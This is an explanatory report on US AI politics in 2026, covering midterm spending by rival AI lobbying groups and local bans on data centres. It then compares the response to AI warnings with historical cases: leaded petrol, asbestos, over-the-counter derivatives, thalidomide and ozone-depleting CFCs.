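AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, backing groups with opposing views on AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

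Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 (85%) were elected to Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). This is weak evidence that its money worked better, because it backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

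That victory also led to protests by OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

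The money is probably more useful for stopping a law than for winning elections. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. Opponents can therefore block such a bill by persuading 41 senators. Leading the Future's spokesman also said after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes.

### Data centres

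Public worry has had a much clearer effect on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A town council can refuse a permit or change its zoning rules without the Senate's approval. In October, TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) cited a count by the news company Heatmap, which found that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned construction. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities, and the governor of Texas froze several projects until they passed an audit.

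It is hard to say how much construction this has stopped. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports Heatmap's estimate that companies cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites another research firm, Relae, which counted 16 stopped projects worth $64 billion between July and September, about half of Heatmap's estimate for those months. Local governments stopped eleven of the 16, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae also found that the number of stopped projects had more than doubled in a year.

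A third tracker found a fall earlier in the year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months. These totals include delays, so they are not directly comparable with the other trackers' totals.

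These sums don't measure how much computing power AI companies will lose. Heatmap estimates that the largest technology companies will spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year, but the money for a cancelled project would have been spent over several years, and its developer may build somewhere else. Opposition also sometimes fails. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

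On 3 November, voters voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres. Of these, 44 went against data centres, one went in favour and two were undecided, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. But most projects in Ohio that already have permits will still go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

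Opponents of data centers cited environmental damage more often than distrust of AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), in The Conversation, reports an August survey that asked 1,000 Americans to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came first (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). A New York Times and Siena poll in early September found a similar order, with water and the environment at 32% and general distrust or dislike of AI at 18%, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The distrust figures include people who simply dislike chatbots, not only those who fear dangerous AI.

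The timing is also evidence against safety as the main motive. Heatmap found that Americans were about evenly split on a nearby data centre in 2025, but 75% were opposed by August 2026, before the September warnings. Attitudes to AI still matter somewhat. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. People may be less willing to tolerate noise and higher bills for a technology they dislike.

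Whatever the motive for zoning bans, a shortage of data centres could slow the training of frontier models. But a ban would be a crude form of caution, because it blocks data centres that serve hospitals as well as those that train dangerous models, and it does nothing about models that already exist.

### After the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and many had campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won House seats. The Conversation's researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after allowing for party and ideology. But about four in ten voters said in the AP Voter Poll that they wanted to express opposition to Trump, which is a simpler explanation for most of the victory. In the New York Times and Siena poll, likely voters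 trusted the Republicans slightly more than the Democrats on data centres (42% to 40%).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) contains the most detailed proposal from a company leader. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

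Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Assessments and resident evaluators, like licences, could shut out smaller rivals unless the law exempted them. The waiting period and the power to block training would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to propose those two measures.

AP reports that, as of 4 December, members of Congress were circulating bills and drafts that would set federal safety standards, require independent evaluation of frontier models, make companies report incidents, or make them keep a "kill switch". Casar now gives priority to a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Legislators had not agreed which ideas to include in a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones.

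Preemption could be the basis of a deal, since the White House wants it and many Democrats want federal safety rules. Supporters of regulation would gain only if the federal rules were stricter than the California and New York rules they replaced. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, as well as Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

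## What happened when early warnings about earlier technologies went unheeded?

So far, the US has responded to warnings about AI mostly with disclosure rules and voluntary promises. Officials also heard early warnings about leaded petrol, asbestos and the financial contracts known as over-the-counter derivatives. They left all three on the market with few or no limits, and restricted them properly only after serious damage. These cases cannot show how often warnings are right, because people remember these warnings for having been at least largely right.

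| Case | Early warning | First binding national limits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973, after 51 years | 1996, after 73 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931, after 33 years | 1999, after 101 years |
| Over-the-counter derivatives, United States | 1998 | 2010, after 12 years | None |

### A warning before the first sale

An engine gets more work out of petrol if the piston squeezes the fuel and air harder before the spark lights them. But when squeezed harder, the ordinary petrol of the 1920s burned too abruptly and made the engine knock. On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio tried adding tetraethyl lead, and the engine ran quietly, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*.

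In October 1922, a few months before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He knew of several severe cases of lead poisoning among people making the additive, and expected lead dust to hang in the air of busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have carried them out objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*).

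Sam Altman defended the release of chatbots on similar grounds in 2023. Ordinary use reveals faults that appear quickly and that users can trace to the product, but it was a poor way to detect chronic lead poisoning, which develops over years and resembles many other illnesses.

The surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, also wrote to the chairman of DuPont, General Motors' partner in the venture. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that the companies had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

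A study did follow, and the manufacturers gained more control over it each time they renegotiated the contract. General Motors paid for it and the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, did the experiments. The September 1923 agreement left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924, General Motors obtained the right to comment on manuscripts first. Two months later Ethyl, the new company that sold the additive, asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in letters to each other, in case the letters leaked.

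Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked with tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters and labour activists then uncovered at least six earlier deaths at plants in Dayton and in Deepwater, New Jersey, bringing the total to at least eleven. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts it at 13 to 15. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years.

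The day after the fifth worker died, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from leaded petrol did not endanger the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate. His colleague Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, wanted an investigation by a public body above suspicion of bias.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called industry, labour and scientists to Washington on 20 May 1925. In his opening remarks, recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he said that no federal law would let the service control interstate shipments of the fuel even if it proved harmful, and that only states and cities could restrict it. He added that he had been assured no such measures would be necessary.

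Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the continued development of motor fuels was essential to civilisation. The leading critic, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. Collingridge's book described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, 55 years later.

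The argument that prevailed came from Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old physician whom General Motors had hired a year earlier. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes his promise that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once "if it can be shown" that it was an actual hazard. But Kehoe said they would not discard something so valuable "on the basis of opinion". The medical director of a New York hospital, who had treated 39 of the poisoned workers, argued instead that because the fuel was under suspicion, it should stay off the market until somebody had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

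Most of the public health officials were closer to Kehoe's position. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the statistics of large cities to justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if leaded fuel were dangerous, 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings. Hayhurst was also a consultant for Ethyl, which his allies in the labour movement did not know. In a private letter, he agreed with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that the country could not "survive among the nations" if it imposed restrictions on that basis. Opponents of AI regulation now make a similar argument about competition with China.

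### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in 1925. Suppose a product has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H*, and restricting it would cost *C*. A government that only compares expected costs should restrict the product when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the possible harm is ten times the cost of restriction, a probability above 10% is enough. Kehoe's rule required near certainty, however large the possible harm.

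The hospital director's rule, by contrast, is too strict. It would keep a useful product off the market because of a tiny chance of a small harm, and nobody can prove that anything is completely safe. A spokesman for the lead industry made this fair point in 1975. But it does not justify Kehoe's rule, since a government can ask for good evidence of safety without asking for certainty.

It also matters who can collect the evidence. The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven experts to report by January if possible. Ethyl stopped sales in May 1925 while the committee worked, and Hamilton thought the critics had made great progress. The committee examined 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 who used ordinary petrol, and 61 men from factories with a known lead problem. In January 1926 it reported that there were "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol,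 provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

A study of 134 men could easily have missed a serious danger. If leaded petrol had poisoned one in every thousand men doing such work, the chance of finding even one case would have been about one in eight. The study also included no children, who turned out to be the most vulnerable, and the men had used the fuel for only about two years.

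The committee warned that wider and longer use of leaded gasoline might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Many of its members thought the study "half baked", according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*. But newspapers reported that the fuel had been found safe, sales resumed in June 1926, and the publicly funded research never took place. Kehoe advised that industry should pay for research instead, and he conducted it.

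Officials did not ban leaded gasoline in 1925 and 1926 because they thought a ban required more than a suspicion of harm. They took the warning seriously enough to study it for seven months, but afterwards the people with the most to lose from stronger evidence were in charge of looking for it. The companies' enthusiasm mattered more than that of drivers, who bought the fuel willingly, but from pumps labelled "Ethyl" rather than "lead".

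### Patterson against Kehoe

For the next four decades, industry funded almost all American research on lead, and most of the money went to Kehoe. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Needleman points out that both comparison groups were contaminated. The workers were in the same plant as the additive, and the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead.

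Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while measuring the age of the Earth. His samples and chemicals contained far more lead than theory predicted, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep it out. His 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, distinguished the *typical* amount of lead, which most people have, from the *natural* amount, which they would have if nobody had mined and burned it. Kehoe had treated the two as the same. Patterson estimated that Americans typically had at least 100 times the natural amount in their blood. City air contained more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, about 2,000 times the natural level of about 0.0005.

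These figures refuted the claim that current exposure was natural, but they did not prove that it was harmful. Because Patterson had no patients, he had to argue for harm indirectly. He reasoned that the body responds to a poison by degrees, so the recognised cases were probably the severe end of a range that included many milder ones. Kehoe, by contrast, treated lead poisoning as something a person either had or did not have.

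Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see Patterson's faults, including that he was "woefully ignorant" of the biology. Patterson wrote in 1992 that representatives of Ethyl had offered him money for research that would produce favourable results. After he turned them down, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him dismissed.

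In June 1966, both men testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. According to the transcript of 9 June in the U.S. Senate's *Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution* (1966), Kehoe said that the situation was "in no sense urgent" and that no other question in air pollution had been studied so intensively. Muskie asked whether, if a completely non-toxic substitute could do the same job as lead, it would be desirable to switch for the sake of health. Kehoe would not accept the assumption that such a substitute existed. As a matter of principle, he said, "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment". Lead had gone into petrol in 1923 without any such investigation. Muskie repeated the question several times, until Kehoe agreed that he would trade any risk for the certainty of safety.

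Patterson testified about a week later. Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish between natural, typical and contaminated levels, and Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He also told the senators that health agencies violated their duty when they worked with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

### The phase-down and children's blood

Federal limits came seven years after the hearings, and health was only one of the reasons. In January 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol by July 1974, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to control other pollutants. In November, EPA (1973) announced limits on lead to protect public health. Refiners had to cut the average lead content to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and to 0.6 grams by July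 1978. The agency put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. It is hard to know how quickly lead would have disappeared if it had not damaged converters.

Ethyl sued and won at first, but in March 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the limits. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the court held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without waiting for proof that harm had occurred. The court thus rejected Kehoe's rule, at least for fuel additives, half a century after he stated it. By 1988 refiners were using 99% less lead in motor fuel, according to the National Academies. The Clean Air Act banned the remaining leaded fuel from 1 January 1996, except in aircraft, racing cars and farm machinery. By then, leaded fuel made up 0.6% of sales (EPA 1996).

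The average amount of lead in the blood of American children aged one to five fell about 95%, from 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 0.83 in 2011–2016, according to government figures quoted in Quest Diagnostics' *Blood Lead Declines, CDC Changes Reference Value* (2021). The United States now recommends action when a child's blood lead level reaches 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young children had more than 5 in the late 1970s.

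Exposure to lead from sources other than petrol also fell. Manufacturers took lead out of household paint and food cans, and the closing of two local smelters may explain part of the decline found in a recent study of lead in old hair samples from Utah. But *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, found that blood lead fell in every country with data after lead was removed from petrol, and those countries did not all clean up their other sources at the same time. People are still living with the harm from leaded petrol. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small children.

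The safest estimate of what earlier action could have prevented covers the last part of the delay. By the early 1970s, Americans were burning more than 200,000 tons of lead a year in petrol. If the phase-down had begun in 1966, right after the hearings, and then followed the same course, it would have kept about 1.4 million tons out of the air. Nriagu estimates the total between 1926 and 1985 at more than 6 million tons, so those seven years, when use was at its height, account for nearly a quarter of it.

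A ban in 1925 would have prevented almost all of it, but that is much closer to guesswork. *Ethyl lead gas history* argues that executives falsely claimed to have no alternative, and other oil companies later made high-octane petrol without lead. Even so, a ban might have left drivers with weaker engines for some years, and nobody had tested the alternatives for safety. More modestly, Congress could have paid for the research that the committee requested. Patterson's methods did not exist in 1926, but independent researchers could have compared blood lead in city and country children long before the 1960s.

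### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibres resist heat and can be woven into cloth or mixed into cement. Manufacturers sold it as a "magic mineral", and it saved lives by preventing fires. The history of the British warnings comes mostly from David Gee and Morris Greenberg's chapter in *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case histories.

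In the factory inspectors' report for 1898, inspector Lucy Deane listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that had demonstrably injured workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. In 1899, a London physician, Montague Murray, began treating a man with badly scarred lungs who had spent 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man said that ten others who had worked in the same room had all died.

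Murray told a government committee on industrial diseases about the case in 1906, but added that the disease should become rarer because factories were now said to control the dust better. The committee did not add the disease to the list of illnesses that entitled workers to compensation. That same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among workers at one Normandy mill. The British factory department reconsidered the question in 1911 and 1917 and decided both times that it had too little evidence to do more.

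The evidence that asbestos was harmful was thin partly because nobody traced workers who had left. Counting the sick at a factory misses those who became too ill to work, and asbestos usually takes decades to kill. Even without proof, some American and Canadian life insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, presumably because an insurer that guesses wrong loses its own money.

For the first three decades, the warning about asbestos went unheeded because it was not believed. The first proper survey came in 1930, when Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer, found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers and in most of those who had done the work for 20 years. Parliament approved dust controls the next year.

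The asbestos regulations of 1931 did too little. They covered workers in the dustiest factory processes but not the much larger number of people who later sawed, sprayed and stripped asbestos in shipyards and on building sites. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also dealt only with scarring of the lungs, not cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The company tried to stop him from publishing the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines.

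The asbestos industry could accept that asbestos scarred lungs and still ask for proof that it caused cancer, then for proof that it did so at lower doses, and then for proof about white asbestos, the most widely used kind. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. Mesothelioma was still killing about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s because it typically appears several decades after exposure.

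Enthusiasm for asbestos was broader than for leaded petrol, extending beyond the manufacturers to builders, navies and fire safety authorities. The workers who breathed the dust had less say over the use of asbestos, and most tenants and schoolchildren in buildings lined with it had none.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved some €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. The estimate depends on a forecast of deaths up to 2030 and assumes that builders would have found safe substitutes in 1965, so it could be far off. But asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma, which makes its victims easier to count than those of lead, whose effects on a child's intelligence look like ordinary variation.

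Deane's evidence would have justified installing extractor fans in 1898, though a ban would have been hard to justify. Factories already used fans against other dusts, they cost little compared with the material's value, and they would have prevented a good deal of lung disease even if Deane had been wrong about asbestos in particular. They would not have helped the builders and shipyard workers of the 1950s, who needed someone to reassess the danger as the uses of asbestos changed.

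### A regulator who asked questions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges. Others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are privately negotiated contracts between two parties, so in the 1990s outsiders could not see who owed what to whom, and nobody had general authority to find out.

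In 1996 Brooksley Born, a lawyer, became head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees futures exchanges. On 7 May 1998 the commission issued a "concept release", a request for public comment made before an agency proposes any rule. The commission asked whether over-the-counter dealers should have to keep records, disclose risks, hold capital against losses or settle trades through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects a deposit from each.

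The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt said they had "grave concerns" about the release. Their legal argument had some merit, because federal law made futures contracts unenforceable if people traded them off an exchange. If Born's questions suggested that some private derivatives were really futures, a party that was losing money might try to get out of its contract. But Congress could have removed that doubt with a sentence or two of legislation while leaving the agency free to set rules. Greenspan went further in July, when he told the House banking committee that "regulation of derivatives transactions that are privately negotiated by professionals is unnecessary", because professionals would look after their own interests.

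Within two months the professionals had failed to do so. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, had borrowed enormous sums and held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. It nearly collapsed in September 1998, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 financial firms to rescue it with $3.6 billion. Born told the House committee on 1 October that the episode should be a wake-up call. Later that month, Congress barred her agency from making new rules on these derivatives until the following spring.

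Senior officials heard Born's warning immediately, but Congress responded by acting against her. The concept release was a request for information, and its opponents treated the request itself as the danger. This put Born in a worse position than Henderson in 1925. The risks couldn't be measured without the records she was asking about, and nobody would require those records without evidence of the risks. Banks and senior officials were enthusiastic about these contracts, but the public played no part because few people outside finance had heard of them.

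Born left office in June 1999. In December 2000, President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most over-the-counter derivatives between large institutions from regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, or about 30% a year, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

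Face value greatly exaggerates the amount at stake, because two parties can swap interest payments on $100 million without either ever owing the other more than a small part of that sum. In June 2008, replacing all the contracts at market prices would have cost $20 trillion, about 3% of their face value. That cost had grown from $3 trillion in 2000, almost as fast as the face value had.

### Did derivatives cause the crisis of 2008?

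The most damaging contracts were credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold them on about $79 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages, without the reserves it would have set aside for ordinary insurance. When those securities lost value, AIG's customers demanded collateral that it did not have. The government lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008 and eventually raised its commitments to $182 billion.

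The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, split along party lines in 2011. The majority concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis and called the 2000 act a key turning point. Peter Wallison, one of four dissenters, blamed government housing policy. He argued that AIG was the only firm known to have failed because of its credit default swaps, and that the commission had found no evidence that these swaps spread the crisis from firm to firm.

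Wallison is right that derivatives in general were not the problem. About two-thirds of the $673 trillion were interest-rate contracts, which caused little trouble, and less than a tenth were credit default swaps. Banks would also have lost heavily on bad mortgages without derivatives. But AIG was a large exception, and it is hard to tell how far its failure would have spread, because the government paid its customers in full. Credit default swaps also let investors bet on the same mortgages many times over, so total losses could exceed what the homeowners had borrowed. Derivatives probably did not start the crisis but made it worse and harder to contain.

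Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had been partly wrong to trust lenders to protect themselves, and Levitt has said he regrets opposing Born. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required dealers to report their trades, send standard swaps through clearing houses and post collateral on many of the others. These requirements address many of the questions in the concept release from twelve years earlier.

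Such rules might have saved AIG. If sellers had needed to set aside even 10% of what they guaranteed, to pick an illustrative figure, the company would have had to set aside $7.9 billion before it sold those swaps. It would very likely have sold fewer of them, and regulators would plausibly have seen the position building up. But whether rules from 1998 would have covered those swaps is guesswork, because the market for credit default swaps was tiny then, the dealers might have moved the business to London, and a later Congress could have repealed the rules while everything still seemed to be going well.

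## When did early caution change the outcome?

When Brooksley Born asked for information about derivatives, Congress barred her agency from making rules on them. Frances Kelsey, a US drug regulator, had more power in 1960 when she asked for more information about the sleeping pill thalidomide, because the company could not sell it until she was satisfied. Her refusal to approve it spared at least hundreds of American children from death or severe deformity. Limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer prevented much greater harm. The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves, a pause in genetic engineering in 1974, is harder to judge because the danger they feared seems to have been very small.

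### The sleeping pill that America did not approve

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it because it relieved nausea, as Warsh (2018) recounts. It eventually reached 46 countries, and advertisements called it completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history and effects.

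On 12 September 1960, the American company William S. Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the file to its newest medical officer, the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey, who had reviewed only one application before. In a memoir quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she recalled that her supervisors expected the application to be "a very easy one".

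US law already required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* explains that Congress passed this rule in 1938, the year after a liquid antibiotic containing a chemical related to antifreeze killed 105 people. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug went on sale automatically. Kelsey remembered this happening at least once, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*. She had no backlog because she was new. Each time she declared Merrell's application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days began again.

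Kelsey objected that Merrell had too few reports from doctors and that most of them were testimonials, not proper studies. In December 1960, the British Medical Journal published a report of nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that harmed an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus, and she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell's executives visited her and telephoned her superior. Upworthy Science's *How one doctor single handedly saved thousands of babies from birth defects* quotes her May 1961 letter to one of them, which said that the burden of proof "lies with the applicant". In 1925, Robert Kehoe had persuaded officials to adopt the opposite rule for leaded petrol.

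Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. It stops arms and legs from forming only if a woman takes it during about two weeks of early pregnancy, and the damage shows months later, at birth. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a Grünenthal employee who took samples home to his pregnant wife. Their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug went on sale. The German geneticist Widukind Lenz did not link the drug to birth defects until November 1961, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month, and Merrell gave up its American application four months later.

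Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Early warnings usually fail because other people don't believe them, and premarket approval removes most of the need to convince them. To block thalidomide, Kelsey only had to find the evidence of safety inadequate. She did not have to convince Congress, the public or Merrell that the drug was dangerous, and she could not have done so in early 1961, when her best evidence was a report of painful arms and legs. Most Americans first heard of her in July 1962, when the Washington Post told the story after the danger had passed.

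Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17, which is probably too low because doctors kept poor records of who had received the drug. The usual worldwide estimate is more than 10,000. Canada is the best guide to what would have happened without Kelsey. Merrell began selling thalidomide there in April 1961, and it stayed on the market until March 1962. More than 100 Canadian survivors were later officially recognized. The United States had about nine times as many births, so a similar period of sale would have left roughly 900 survivors or more, and many other babies would have died. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits her with saving "perhaps thousands", which is plausible if American doctors had prescribed the drug more freely than Canadian ones.

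Many of the American cases happened because of a gap in the law. *Orphans in the Market* explains that companies could freely give doctors unapproved drugs as long as the label said they were for investigation. Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors this way, and some of them simply handed it to patients.

The public had an influence only afterwards. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for some time to pass a bill to lower drug prices and tighten control of the industry, but he lacked enough support. *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* reports that news of Kelsey's role raised public support for stricter rules, and Congress passed a much-changed version of the bill in October 1962. It left out most of the provisions on price competition. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as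 safe, gave the FDA control over trials, and ended approval by default. One drawback was that new drugs took longer to arrive.

### A prediction about spray cans

Thomas Midgley, who had led the research that produced leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so they were much safer in refrigerators than ammonia or sulphur dioxide. Manufacturers later used them to make foam, clean electronics and push deodorant out of spray cans.

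In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper in Nature predicting that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. They reasoned as follows:

- CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere.
- Strong ultraviolet light there breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl).
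- The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
- A free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The reactions leave the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. But the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

Molina and Rowland testified before a House subcommittee in December 1974. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told the same hearing that the company would stop making them if credible science showed that they threatened health. Kehoe had made nearly the same promise about leaded petrol, and neither he nor DuPont specified how much evidence would be enough.

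People acted on this warning much sooner, mainly because the most common use of CFCs was easy to replace. About half of American CFCs went into spray cans, and a pump, a roll-on or another propellant did the same job. Sales of CFC sprays fell steeply before any federal rule took effect. The manufacturer Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed a ban the same year. People lost almost nothing by switching deodorants, whereas giving up a chatbot means losing a useful tool, so a fairly mild worry was enough to change what they bought.

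The National Academy of Sciences largely supported the prediction in 1976. It estimated that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2% to 20%. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency act on harm to the stratosphere that it could reasonably anticipate, without waiting for proof. The next year, federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans, but most of Europe did not.

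Progress then stopped for several years. CFCs were harder to replace in their remaining uses, such as refrigeration. Producers and their customers formed a lobby in 1980 to fight a proposed limit on total production, which the Reagan administration did not pursue. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes. The science also seemed less alarming, which gave legislators who followed the official forecasts good reason to relax. The National Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979 but had fallen to between 2% and 4% by 1984.

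In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third each spring. While this hole in the ozone layer was forming, official forecasts of ozone loss had been falling. No model had predicted the hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds in the very cold air over Antarctica.

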